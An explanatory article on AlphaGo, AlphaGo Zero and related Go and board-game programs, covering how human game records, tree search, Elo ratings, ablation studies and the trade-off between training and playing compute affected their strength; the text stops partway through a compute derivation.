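# Human game records and computing power in AlphaGo and its successors

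## Go programs, human game records and the two kinds of computing power

DeepMind, an AI company that Google owns, built AlphaGo, a computer program that plays the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. DeepMind had trained it partly on human game records (stored games between people), from which it learned to reproduce the moves of good players. In October 2017 the company presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without such records and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had played Lee.

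In Go, leaving out human games did not lower a program's final strength, but it did require a great deal of computation, because a program without human examples has to generate its own games to learn from. For AlphaZero, a 2018 DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi in this way, generating the Go games took roughly 1.5 million TPU-hours, according to *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026). (A TPU is Google's own chip for running neural networks.) In the video game StarCraft II, however, DeepMind's program was far weaker when the researchers withheld human games.

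People often conflate several claims about human data. Human games might be necessary for a program to learn anything useful. They might be unnecessary but still save computing power. Or they might limit final strength, because a program that imitates people also reproduces their mistakes. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, wrote that expert data may "impose a ceiling" on such systems. Evidence for one of these claims need not support another. For example, a program could end up stronger without human games but need a hundred times as much computation to get there.

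### The game and its size

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a 19×19 grid. The stones never move. A stone, or a connected string of stones of one colour, must have at least one empty point next to it, and is removed when the opponent fills the last one. Players may pass, but they may not recreate an earlier board position. The game ends after two passes in a row, and the player who controls more of the board, counting occupied and surrounded points, wins. White receives a few points for moving second, 7½ under the American Go Association rules (AGA, 1991), and the half point prevents draws.

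John Tromp's page *The game of Go* states the logical rules of Go in ten lines. People usually stop playing before every boundary is closed and agree on which stones are dead. DeepMind used the scoring from Tromp's version for AlphaGo Zero's training games because a program playing against itself can't make such an agreement, which would leave the score undefined.

In principle a computer could solve Go by following every possible sequence of moves to the end and working backwards, but there are far too many sequences. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, gives figures of about 250 legal moves per position and about 150 moves per game, which makes 250¹⁵⁰, or roughly 10³⁶⁰, sequences. A machine that had checked a billion billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than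 10³⁶. Chess, with about 35 legal moves per position and 80 moves per game, has fewer sequences by a factor of more than 10²⁰⁰, as Dean (2026) notes in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*. Storing an answer for each position instead of each sequence is also infeasible, because Go has 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, according to Hassabis (2026) in *From games to biology and beyond*.

A program therefore has to cut the tree down. It can look at fewer moves in each position, and it can stop before the end of the game and estimate who is winning. Chess programs had long relied on good estimates, but nobody had found a good enough way to make them in Go. For years the best Go programs stayed around strong amateur level, as Plaat (2026) recalls in *Learning to Play*.

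### From a board position to a move

To choose a move, the 2016 AlphaGo first passed the current position to its policy network, a neural network that gave each legal move a probability of being chosen. Most of the 250 or so moves got a probability near zero, and the program spent little time on them.

Next comes the tree search, a look ahead through possible move sequences that consists of many short simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and walks down the tree of moves already examined. At every step it takes the move with the highest value of

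$$Q + c \cdot P \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1+N}$$

Here Q is the average result of earlier simulations through that move, on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win). P is the probability from the policy network, N is the number of earlier visits to the move, and N_total is the number of visits to all moves in that position. The constant c, which DeepMind set to 5, controls how much the search explores.

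In an invented example, 100 simulations have run. Move A has a probability of 0.4, 60 visits and an average result of 0.10. Move B has a probability of 0.1, 5 visits and an average of 0.20. A's score is 0.10 + 5 × 0.4 × 10/61, about 0.43, and B's is 0.20 + 5 × 0.1 × 10/6, about 1.03, so the next simulation tries B. If B's average stays at 0.20, then after 16 more visits its score has dropped to 0.44, just under A's 0.45, and the search goes back to A. The search therefore tries promising moves that have had few visits, and the probabilities from the policy network matter less as results come in.

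When a simulation reached a position at the edge of the tree, AlphaGo evaluated it in two ways. The value network estimated who would win from that position, and a rollout quickly and roughly played the game out to the end. Rollouts used a much simpler policy that picked a move in 2 microseconds, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network. AlphaGo averaged the two evaluations with equal weight, then updated Q and N for every move along the path.

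When its thinking time ran out, the program played the move with the most visits. DeepMind preferred this to the move with the highest average because a few lucky simulations can inflate an average. Silver and colleagues illustrate the whole procedure with a position from an informal game against Fan Hui, the European champion. Fan Hui did not play the reply that AlphaGo's search had predicted, but in commentary after the game he preferred the predicted move.

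AlphaGo Zero simplified the procedure by using a single network to predict both the move probabilities and the winner, and by removing rollouts. During training it ran 1,600 simulations for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds.

### Learning from people and learning from self-play

Supervised learning trains a network to reproduce given answers. For AlphaGo, the researchers took some 30 million positions from KGS, an online Go server, and adjusted the policy network to make the move a person had played in each position more probable. This step did not take into account whether that person won the game.

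The 2016 AlphaGo also used self-play, which is training on games that a program plays against itself or earlier versions of itself. After the supervised stage, DeepMind had copies of the policy network play each other and made the winner's moves more probable and the loser's less so. The value network learned from another 30 million positions, each from a separate self-play game. Comparing the 2016 program with AlphaGo Zero therefore means comparing training on both human games and self-play with training on self-play alone.

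AlphaGo Zero began with random weights and random moves. During training it chose every move by tree search, and the researchers adjusted the network to match the search's move probabilities and predict the winner. This works because the search usually finds better moves than the network does alone, so matching the search improves the network, which then makes the next round of search stronger.

DeepMind's researchers distinguish four versions by name:

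| Version | Date | Opponent and result | Human games in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | Fan Hui, 5–0 | yes |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | Lee Sedol, 4–1 | yes |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | leading professionals online, 60–0 | yes, at the start |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 (publication) | AlphaGo Lee, 100–0 | none |

Master also defeated Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player (Silver and Hassabis, *AlphaGo Zero*, 2017). Zero played its matches against other programs.

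### Training compute and playing compute

Training compute is the computation used to produce a program, including generating its self-play games. Playing compute is what the finished program uses to choose its moves. The two can differ greatly. For the 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind trained the policy network on human positions for about three weeks with 50 GPUs (chips that run neural networks quickly), refined it by self-play for a day and trained the value network for a week. These times exclude generating the value network's 30 million games. Against Fan Hui, AlphaGo ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 GPUs, more than three times as many GPUs as any stage of network training had used. AlphaGo Zero relied more heavily on training compute. It played on a single machine with 4 TPUs, but its first, three-day training run used 4.9 million self-play games.

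Within limits, compute used in training and compute used during play can replace each other. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, then had them play with search trees of different sizes. On the 9×9 board, ten times more training compute made up for about fifteen times less playing compute, down to the point where the program did no search at all. Jones had expected the same improvement to take much less compute during play than in training. Jones's eventual explanation was that search during a game only has to improve the choice in one position, while training has to improve the network across all of them.

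The amount of playing compute that extra training can replace depends on how strong the program already is. Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference*, which repeated and extended the Hex experiments, found that for weak programs a tenfold increase in training compute reduced the compute needed in play about fortyfold. Near perfect play, it took about forty times the training compute to reduce playing compute some thirteenfold, and at perfect play more training brought no further reduction. Go on a full board is much further from perfect play than Hex on a small one, so these numbers should not be applied to Go. I think it is safe to say, though, that a program's strength at a given moment depends on both kinds of compute, and that a rating is incomplete unless the playing hardware is stated with it.

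The computing power needed for self-play also varies. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained a program called QZero on 7 GPUs for five months, without human data or search during training, and it reached a level comparable to AlphaGo's.

### Reading a difference in Elo

Researchers usually express the strength of Go programs as an Elo rating, a scale on which a difference in points implies a probability of winning. If one player is d points above another, the formula is

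$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

For a lead of 200 points, the exponent is −0.5, 10^−0.5 is 0.316, and the winning probability is 1/1.316, or about 76%. A lead of 400 points gives 91%. Both AlphaGo papers print the formula with the constant e in place of 10, but the 2016 paper equates a 230-point lead with a 79% chance of winning, which fits base 10. Using e would give 64%.

Only differences between Elo ratings are meaningful, so the scale needs a reference point. In 2016 Silver and colleagues used Fan Hui's rating of 2,908. For AlphaGo Zero, the researchers included results against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, because ratings based only on games among AlphaGo versions came out unrealistically high. The formula also assumes that strength is transitive: if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C even more often. Jones points out that Elo ratings are uninformative in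 a game like rock-paper-scissors, where this assumption fails.

### Removing a part and training without it

An ablation is an experiment that removes one component and measures the change in performance. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineering researchers, warns that an ablation measures a component's contribution on one benchmark and does not show that the components are independent.

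Silver and colleagues switched off parts of the finished 2016 AlphaGo and had the variants play each other at 5 seconds per move on the same machine. The full program rated 2,890. Its rating fell to 2,416 without the value network, to 2,177 without rollouts, and to 2,077 with a simple pattern-based substitute for the policy network. Removing the rollouts lowered the rating by 713 points and replacing the policy network lowered it by 813, but doing both lowered it by 1,235, well below the sum of 1,526. The ratings also miss some head-to-head differences. The version without the value network rated 239 points above the version without rollouts, which implies that it should win 80% of their games, but it won 61%.

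AlphaGo Zero never used rollouts and was far stronger than the earlier AlphaGo, though a reader in 2016 could reasonably have concluded from those numbers that a strong Go program needs rollouts. DeepMind had designed the earlier program to combine rollouts with a value network's estimates, so switching the rollouts off left that network doing alone a job meant for both. Zero's larger network worked without rollouts from its first training game.

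The same difficulty arises outside Go. Hooker and colleagues, whom *BASED-XAI* (2022) quotes, argued that when a model gets worse after researchers delete part of its input, they cannot tell without retraining whether the deleted part was informative or the model is simply facing inputs unlike any in its training. Removing part of a network can also make that part look less important than it is, because the remaining parts sometimes compensate for it. For one family of networks that label sequences, *Beyond receptive fields* (2026) reports that removal and retraining gave answers that differed by a factor of roughly ten.

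The only way to test the effect of human game records is to train another program without them, because their influence is spread through the network's weights and nobody can switch it off in a finished program. The two programs should have the same network architecture, inputs, search and playing compute. The amount of training compute depends on the question. Giving both programs the same amount shows which kind of training example uses it more efficiently, while training each until it stops improving shows whether human games limit final strength.

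The 100–0 result against AlphaGo Lee meets few of these conditions, since Zero also had a different network, simpler inputs and no rollouts. Master is a closer match because it shares Zero's network design and self-play algorithm, but DeepMind started its training on human games and kept the hand-designed inputs and the rollouts.

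## What human games contributed to the 2016 AlphaGo

DeepMind published no version of the 2016 AlphaGo trained without human games, so no direct comparison exists. In matches, AlphaGo used a policy network and a rollout policy that had both learned from human moves, together with a value network. DeepMind used self-play to improve a copy of the policy network, but this copy only produced training games for the value network and chose no moves against Fan Hui.

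### The game records

Silver and colleagues took 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games on the KGS server. They give the players' ranks as 6 to 9 dan (dan ranks are for advanced players, and 9 is the highest on KGS). In 35.4% of the games, the weaker player started with extra stones. The researchers set aside one million positions for testing and trained on the other 28.4 million. Rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change how a Go position plays, so they could make eight training examples from each position.

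It is not entirely clear how strong the players were. *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014), on an earlier project by some of the same researchers, reports exactly the same totals for its KGS data, 29.4 million positions and 160,000 games. It describes players of varying rank, with more games from the lower dan ranks than from the higher ones, whereas DeepMind's *AlphaGo tutorial slides* give 5 dan and above. Either the data changed while the totals stayed the same, or some of these descriptions are imprecise. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues describe the games only as amateur.

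The rank of the players a program learns to imitate affects how well it plays. Maddison and colleagues gave their network the player's rank as an input, which let them choose the rank it imitated. Against a fixed opponent, a slightly smaller network, it won 49.2% of its games when imitating a 1 dan player, 60.1% for 5 dan and 67.9% for 9 dan. The 2016 AlphaGo did not take rank as an input.

*Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (Tian and Zhu, 2015) describes a Go program built at Facebook in the same period as AlphaGo. Its network learned faster and played better when trained on about 75,000 mostly professional games than on about 145,000 amateur games from the KGS server, presumably because amateur moves are noisier. The comparison wasn't clean, since the network trained on professional games also had extra inputs and learned to predict three moves ahead.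 With more careful tuning, a network trained on KGS games reached comparable strength.

### Predicting human moves

AlphaGo's policy network had 13 layers and received each position as 48 grids of 19×19 numbers. Some grids showed where the stones were and how recently each player had placed them. Others held facts that the designers' code calculated from the position, such as how many empty points each string of stones touched and whether a "ladder", a long chase across the board, would succeed. AlphaGo therefore got some of its Go knowledge from its designers rather than from the game records.

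For a position s in which a person played move a, training adjusted the network's weights σ in the direction

$$\Delta\sigma \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\sigma(a \mid s)}{\partial \sigma}$$

which makes the person's move more probable. After training, DeepMind's most accurate network ranked the human move first in 57.0% of the test positions. The best result from any other research group at the time was 44.4%.

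No program could predict nearly 100% of human moves, because strong players often disagree about the best one. When Maddison and colleagues gave the same task to a 6 dan player on their own team, he predicted about 52% of the moves. For a program that searches, how often the human move ranks near the top of the list matters more than how often it ranks first. Their network ranked the human move among its ten most probable in 94% of positions, so a search guided by such a network can concentrate on about ten moves instead of 250.

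The network with the 57.0% score did not play Fan Hui. It was wider than the match network, with 256 filters per layer (a filter is a small pattern detector that the network learns) instead of 192, and the researchers averaged its predictions over all eight orientations of the board. They compared several such networks with the match version, first letting each network choose moves directly and then putting it inside AlphaGo's search:

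| Policy network | Human moves predicted | Games won without search | Games won with search | Time per evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 filters | 54.6% | 36% | 53% | 2.8 ms |
| 192 filters (match version) | 55.4% | 50% | 50% | 4.8 ms |
| 256 filters | 55.9% | 67% | 55% | 7.1 ms |
| 256 filters, eight orientations | 57.0% | 69% | 5% | 55.3 ms |

Without search, increasing accuracy from 54.6% to 55.9% raised the winning rate from 36% to 67%. With search, most of that advantage disappeared because the more accurate networks were slower and evaluated fewer positions in the same time. The most accurate network was more than eleven times slower than the match version and lost 95% of its games.

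### Improving the copy by self-play

The self-play stage started from a copy of the human-trained network. The copy played batches of 128 games against a randomly chosen earlier version of itself, which kept it from adapting too closely to a single opponent. After each batch, the researchers adjusted its weights ρ for every move in every game:

$$\Delta\rho \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\rho(a_t \mid s_t)}{\partial \rho}\,\bigl(z_t - v(s_t)\bigr)$$

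This is the rule from the first stage multiplied by one more factor, z − v. The result z is +1 if the player who made the move went on to win and −1 if that player lost, so the rule makes a winner's moves more probable and a loser's less probable. The term v is the expected result from that position. If v was 0.8 and the player won, the update for that move is multiplied by only 0.2. DeepMind set v to zero on the first run and used the value network's estimate on a second, which helped slightly.

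The stage consisted of 10,000 batches, or 1.28 million games, eight times as many as in the KGS data. It took one day on 50 GPUs according to the 2016 paper, or a week according to the slides. The improved copy then won more than 80% of its games against the human-trained network it had started from, a lead of at least 240 Elo points.

Another comparison makes the gain look larger than it was. Without any search, the improved copy won 85% of its games against Pachi, an open-source program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. Silver and colleagues compared this with the 11% won by the best earlier network trained only on human games, which was Maddison and colleagues' network. But Wu, Wu and colleagues (2017), who independently rebuilt the training procedure, attribute the 11% to AlphaGo's own human-trained network in *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go*. In DeepMind's tournament,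 however, AlphaGo's human-trained network won 55% of its games without search against Pachi running 400,000 simulations.

Tian and Zhu's strongest network, trained only on human games, won 72.6% of its games against Pachi at 100,000 simulations, also without search. The settings and versions of Pachi differed, so the percentages aren't exactly comparable, but they suggest that better supervised learning could have closed much of the gap between 11% and 85%. DeepMind's slides put the improved copy at about 3 dan amateur, the same rank that Tian and Zhu's network held on KGS without search.

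### Why the search used the weaker network

DeepMind found that AlphaGo played better when its search used the human-trained network than when it used the copy improved through self-play, even though the copy won four out of five games against the original. Silver and colleagues suggest that people choose "a diverse beam of promising moves", while self-play training concentrates on the single best one.

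The selection formula from the first section shows how this could matter. Suppose that every simulation so far has gone to a favourite move with an average result of 0.20, and that a better move is unvisited and so counts as 0. If the policy network gives the favourite a probability of 0.5 and the better move 0.05, the better move overtakes it after 13 simulations, when it scores 5 × 0.05 × √13, about 0.90, against the favourite's 0.84. If self-play training has sharpened these probabilities to 0.9 and 0.001, the better move is not tried until after about 3,100 simulations. Positions deep in the tree rarely get that many visits, so the search would probably never try the move there. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a policy that is nearly always right can still guide a search poorly, because the search is meant to find the cases where the policy is wrong.

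The results of *Learning Policies from Self-Play with Policy Gradients and MCTS Value Estimates* (2019) fit this explanation. The paper compares policies trained to copy a tree search's choices with policies trained only to choose strong moves. Copying the search preserves its balance between trying the favourite move and exploring alternatives, while training only for strong moves does not encourage exploring. The policies trained only for strong moves were still at least as strong as the others, and clearly stronger in some board games.

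For AlphaGo, the explanation remains a guess, which Silver and colleagues qualify with "presumably". They don't report how much worse the improved copy did in the search. They also don't report trying to spread the copy's probabilities out again, which would have shown whether the lost variety was the cause. If variety was what mattered, human games were a convenient source of it in 2016, but a policy trained to copy a search would have it too.

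The value network, by contrast, worked better in AlphaGo when it learned from the improved copy's games than when it learned from the human-trained network's games.

### Why the value network needed self-play games

DeepMind first tried to train the value network to predict the winner from positions in the KGS games. The mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between the prediction and the result, was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on the test positions. The network had overfitted, meaning that it had memorised how particular games ended and had learned much less about positions in general.

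The cause is the small number of independent game results in the data. Consecutive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same result. The 28.4 million training positions therefore provide 28.4 million moves to learn from but at most 160,000 results, each repeated about 184 times. A large network can learn to recognise the game and recall who won. Taking only one position from each game would remove the repetition, but 160,000 examples are very few for a network of this size.

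DeepMind's solution was to generate some 30 million new games and keep one position from each. For every game, the researchers picked a random number U between 1 and 450. The human-trained network played the first U − 1 moves, the next move was a random legal one, and the improved copy then played both sides to the end. The researchers kept the position just after the random move, together with the game's result. The human-trained network and the random move made the positions more varied, while the improved copy made the results reflect stronger play. After training on these games, the error was 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on the test positions.

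The gap between training and test error shrank from 0.18 to 0.008, which is good evidence that the overfitting had gone. The drop in test error from 0.37 to 0.234 is harder to interpret because the two figures probably come from different kinds of games. Wu and colleagues trained the same type of value network on 30 million of their own self-play games and tested it on 10,000 human games from KGS. Its average error was 0.354, on a scale where calling every position even scores 0.5. Their self-play network was weaker than DeepMind's, which may explain part of the difference from 0.234. Human games are also harder to predict because people make mistakes that turn games around, so much of AlphaGo's apparent improvement may come from easier test positions.

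Human games can teach a network to judge positions, despite the overfitting in 2016. In 2017 Silver and colleagues trained a single network on KGS games to predict both the move and the winner, giving the winner only a hundredth of its usual weight in training. The errors in predicting the winner were 0.177 in training and 0.185 on the test set, so the network overfitted very little. These errors are probably on a different scale from those of 2016, so the fall from 0.37 to 0.185 may not be a halving. The attempt that failed in 2016 used a separate value network trained on a limited number of human results.

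Wu and colleagues' work also helps estimate the compute used to generate games, which the 2016 training times leave out. Generating their 30 million games took about three weeks on four GPUs, or 84 GPU-days. DeepMind used about 1,050 GPU-days for learning human moves, 50 for improving the copy and 350 for the value network. If Wu and colleagues' figure is a fair guide to the compute DeepMind used to generate games, learning to imitate people took about two thirds of the training compute. The share is nearly the same using the longer times on the slides. The game records saved DeepMind from generating examples for the first stage, but that stage still used the most compute.

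### What the ablation measured

The ablation mentioned in the first section also included versions with two or more parts missing. DeepMind calls the pattern-based substitute for the policy network the "tree policy".

| Version | What proposes moves | What evaluates positions | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full program | policy network | value network and rollouts | 2890 |
| Without value network | policy network | rollouts | 2416 |
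| Without rollouts | policy network | value network | 2177 |
| Without policy network | tree policy | value network and rollouts | 2077 |
| Value network only | tree policy | value network | 1655 |
| Policy network alone, no search | policy network | nothing | 1517 |
| Rollouts only | tree policy | rollouts | 1457 |

Crazy Stone, the strongest of the other programs in the tournament, was rated 1929. When the human-trained policy network played without search, it was about 400 points weaker than Crazy Stone. Adding search and rollouts made it almost 500 points stronger than Crazy Stone, a gain of 899 points from computation during play.

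The 813 points that AlphaGo lost without its policy network probably don't measure the value of human games, because the tree policy that replaced the network probably learned from human games too. Silver and colleagues do not state what data they trained the tree policy on, but they describe it as similar to the rollout policy with more features, about 142,000 patterns and simple facts compared with about 110,000. The rollout policy learned from 8 million positions in human games on Tygem, another Go server, and predicted the human move 24.2% of the time. If the tree policy also learned from human games, the 813 points measure the difference between a good imitation of human players and a crude one.

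The value network also depended on human games, although its final training included none. The human-trained network played the openings of the value network's training games, and an improved copy, which had started from the human-trained weights, produced the results the value network learned to predict. Every version with a value network therefore depends indirectly on the KGS records.

The version without the value network is close to a test of how far human games alone could take AlphaGo's design, because its policy network and rollouts both learned from human moves and no part of it came from self-play. It won 98% of its games against Crazy Stone, but its rating of 2416 was about 490 points below Fan Hui's 2908. Adding the value network raised the rating by 474 points, and the full program beat the human-only version in 95% of their games. Tian and Zhu's program, which also combined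 search with a network trained on human games, reached 5 dan on KGS, on a par with the best commercial programs and well short of professionals.

These results suggest that human games limited strength under the conditions of 2016, with these network sizes and one machine for play. A larger network, or more hardware during play, might have raised the limit. The table does not show whether human games were necessary. To test that, DeepMind would have had to start self-play from random weights and train the rollout and tree policies without human moves. The 2016 learning rule would have had difficulty with this, because it treats every move by the winner as good and every move by the loser as bad, and the result of a game between two random players is very weak evidence about any single move. Silver and colleagues give a related reason for the supervised stage, its "immediate feedback and high-quality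 gradients". This implies that human games saved training compute, but the researchers did not measure how much.

By March 2016 DeepMind had reduced AlphaGo's reliance on human games. It trained the value network of the version that played Lee Sedol on fast games that the whole program, including its search, played against itself, rather than on games between copies of a policy network. DeepMind repeated this process several times, using each new value network to help produce better games for training the next. The policy network still began by learning to predict human moves.

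## How much AlphaGo's strength depended on its hardware during play

In the 2016 ablation, Silver and colleagues ran every version of AlphaGo on one machine with 48 ordinary processors (CPUs) and 8 GPUs. In another tournament, they kept the trained networks the same and varied the hardware, so the differences in rating come from the computing power used during play.

| Setup | GPUs | CPUs | Search threads | Elo | Change from the next smaller version |
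|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One machine | 1 | 48 | 40 | 2181 | |
| One machine | 2 | 48 | 40 | 2738 | +557 |
| One machine | 4 | 48 | 40 | 2850 | +112 |
| One machine | 8 | 48 | 40 | 2890 | +40 |
| Many machines | 64 | 428 | 12 | 2937 | +47 |
| Many machines | 112 | 764 | 24 | 3079 | +142 |
| Many machines | 176 | 1202 | 40 | 3140 | +61 |
| Many machines | 280 | 1920 | 64 | 3168 | +28 |

Each search thread runs one simulation at a time, so 40 threads run 40 at once. In the versions that ran on many machines, a master computer held the search tree and sent rollouts and network evaluations to the others.

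AlphaGo's Elo rating varied by 987 points across the hardware configurations tested. On one GPU, it was well below the professional Fan Hui, who was rated 2908. It was about level with him on 8 GPUs and 232 points above him on 176. More hardware alone could therefore raise the same program from amateur to professional strength.

Going from 8 GPUs to 280, a 35-fold increase, raised AlphaGo's Elo rating by 278 points. By the Elo formula, that lead corresponds to winning about 83% of games. When the two versions played each other, the larger one won 81%, with a 95% confidence interval of 65% to 91%.

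The other matches against the 8-GPU version also came out slightly below the formula's predictions. The versions with 64, 112 and 176 GPUs won 52%, 68% and 77% of their games, while their ratings imply 57%, 75% and 81%. Each prediction is within the confidence interval, but the ratings may slightly overstate how much the extra machines helped.

It is unclear how much time the programs had per move. Silver and colleagues give 2 seconds for the hardware study and 5 seconds for the ablation study, yet the 8-GPU program has a rating of 2890 in both. The 176-GPU version's 77% score against that program also appears under both time limits, with the same confidence interval. The two sets of results probably share games, in which case one of the time limits is wrong.

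### Why the second GPU added so much

Silver and colleagues don't explain why a second GPU added 557 points when going from four to eight added only 40, but their description of the search suggests a reason. With one GPU, network evaluations were far scarcer than rollouts. AlphaGo sent positions to a GPU one at a time, and the policy network took 4.8 milliseconds for each, so one GPU could handle about 400 positions in 2 seconds. Rollouts needed no GPU, and a thread could finish about 1,000 per second from an empty board, or up to 80,000 in 2 seconds across 40 threads.

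The 8-GPU program used 2 GPUs for the policy network and 6 for the value network. With a single GPU, both networks presumably had to share it. This would have hurt the policy side because AlphaGo slowed the growth of its tree when the GPUs fell behind, and used cruder move probabilities from the tree policy until the network's arrived. On the value side, AlphaGo calculated the average result of a move as

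$$Q = (1-\lambda)\frac{W_v}{N_v} + \lambda\frac{W_r}{N_r}$$

where W_v is the sum of the value network's estimates for positions reached through that move, N_v is the number of those estimates, and W_r and N_r are the same quantities for rollouts. With λ at 0.5, the value network's average counted for half of Q however few estimates it contained, and with one overloaded GPU it would often have contained very few.

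The one-GPU program was rated 235 points lower than a version that had no value network but ran the policy network on 8 GPUs. A single GPU apparently could not run even the policy network fast enough for the search.

Too few search threads could also limit AlphaGo's strength. With 8 GPUs and a single thread, its rating was 2203, almost the same as with 40 threads and one GPU. Doubling the threads to 2, 4 and 8 added 190, 171 and 101 points, and going from 32 to 40 added 23. The last four GPUs on the single machine may have added little because the program was short of CPUs, so their small gain doesn't show that more network evaluations had stopped being useful.

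The number of search threads probably also explains why the 64-GPU version won only 52% of its games against the single machine, despite having eight times as many GPUs. It ran 12 threads, while the single machine ran 40. Cutting the single machine's threads from 40 to 16 lowered its rating by 112 points. When DeepMind increased the GPUs from 64 to 112, it also doubled the threads, and the rating rose by 142 points.

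### Diminishing returns

From 8 to 280 GPUs, each doubling added about 54 Elo points on average. Some slowing of these gains is unavoidable in a tree search, because the number of positions multiplies with every further move. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives the example of a game with 10 possible moves per turn. Looking four moves ahead takes 10,000 evaluations, and looking six ahead takes 1,000,000, a hundred times as many. AlphaGo's networks reduce the number of moves worth examining, but the growth remains exponential.

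Sixty-four simultaneous simulations are also worth less than 64 run in sequence, because each has to choose its path before the others have reported their results. Without a correction, they would all choose the same path. AlphaGo avoided this by temporarily counting three extra losses for every move on a path in progress. This spread the simulations out, but it also sent some of them to moves that a one-at-a-time search would have skipped.

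### What search adds to a fixed network

DeepMind measured the effect of removing search from AlphaGo Zero. In the 2017 tournament, Silver and colleagues entered the network alone as a player that chose its most probable move, and it rated 3055. The same network with tree search, on 4 TPUs at 5 seconds per move, rated 5185. By the Elo formula, a gap of 2130 points means that the network alone would win about one game in 210,000. No match could measure such a low win rate directly, so the figure depends on chains of opponents of intermediate strength.

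In self-play, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations in 0.4 seconds. At that speed, it could run about 20,000 in 5 seconds, a little over 14 doublings from a single evaluation. Each doubling added roughly 150 Elo points on average.

Even without looking ahead, the bare network rated only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which used 176 GPUs for its search. The 2016 policy network had rated 1517 without search, so the network alone had improved by about 1,500 points. The ratings come from two different tournaments, but AlphaGo Fan's is almost the same in both (3140 and 3144), so the comparison should be reasonable.

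Researchers have since measured the strength of KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned by self-play, with search ranging from none to thousands of simulations per move. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), one KataGo network without search plays like a weak professional, at about 2738 on a scale used for human professionals. It reaches about 3063 with 8 simulations per move, is superhuman beyond 128, and reaches about 4500 with 512. Across networks of different quality, strength rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of simulations, and better networks followed similar curves at higher ratings.

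KataGo gained about 240 rating points from each doubling of simulations between 8 and 512, more than four times what AlphaGo gained from each doubling of GPUs above 8. Part of the difference arises because doubling AlphaGo's GPUs did not double its useful simulations. KataGo's ratings also come from games among KataGo networks and assume that strength is transitive, both of which can exaggerate rating gaps.

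Braun (2026) avoided that problem in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* by rating a self-taught chess network against a different program, Stockfish 13, at fixed search limits. The network had trained for 2.5 days on eight consumer GPUs.

| Simulations per move | Elo | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1658 | |
| 100 | 2456 | +798 |
| 1,000 | 2925 | +469 |
| 10,000 | 3114 | +189 |
| 100,000 | 3251 | +137 |

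The last tenfold increase added 137 points, or about 41 per doubling. The largest search ran 16 simulations at once, while searches of up to 1,000 simulations ran them one at a time, so some of the slowdown may come from the same parallelism that affected AlphaGo. Draws also compress the ratings by pulling scores towards 50%, and 56 of the 100 games were drawn in the match that produced the 3251 rating.

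### Computing power and Elo across many programs

Thompson and colleagues asked the same question about the history of computer chess and Go. They gathered ratings and computing power for 31 chess programs built between 1957 and 2019 and for 104 observations of Go programs since 1990, then fitted a line of the form

$$\text{Elo} = a + b \cdot \log_{10}(\text{computing power})$$

Ten times more computing power went with 242 more points in chess and 246 more in Go, and a doubling went with about 74 more in either game. The team that built Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, had planned its hardware using a similar figure of 200 points for each tenfold increase in speed.

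Computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings in chess but 49% in Go. Go programs were typically about 400 points from the line fitted to their ratings and computing power, a distance equivalent to a fortyfold difference in computing power. In AlphaGo's own hardware study, the program gained 709 points from 1 GPU to 8, where the slope for Go predicts 222, and 278 points from 8 to 280, where it predicts 380.

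Thompson and colleagues attribute the remaining variation in chess to things like better algorithms. I don't think the percentages can separate hardware from algorithms that way, because later programs tended to have both faster machines and better methods. The regression therefore counts simultaneous improvements in method as effects of hardware. Thompson and colleagues defend a causal reading by pointing to engineers' experiments and to the large sums people paid for faster machines. These are good reasons to believe that more computing power makes a program stronger, which AlphaGo's table confirms, but they don't establish that each tenfold increase adds 245 points.

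Comparisons on the same or less hardware show how much method matters. Thompson and colleagues mention a study which found that a modern chess algorithm would have reached Kasparov's level on a single 1994 personal computer. AlphaGo Zero, running on 4 TPUs, was rated 1446 points above AlphaGo Lee, which ran on 48. The regression would have predicted a rating about 265 points below AlphaGo Lee's for a program with a twelfth of the chips.

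### Training compute in place of playing compute

AlphaGo Zero needed fewer chips during play partly because DeepMind had used more computation to train its network. Jones measured this trade-off in experiments with the game Hex. On every board size, strength also rose by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in training compute, so a program with twice its opponent's training compute won about two games in three. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that strength also rose predictably with network size in Connect Four and Pentago.

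Jones's exchange rate implies a rule for dividing computation. If ten times the training compute T saves fifteen times the playing compute p at equal strength, then p is proportional to T^−1.18, because log₁₀ 15 is 1.18. Someone who wants a program of a given strength to play n games pays T + np in total. The total is smallest when

$$T = 1.18 \cdot n \cdot p$$

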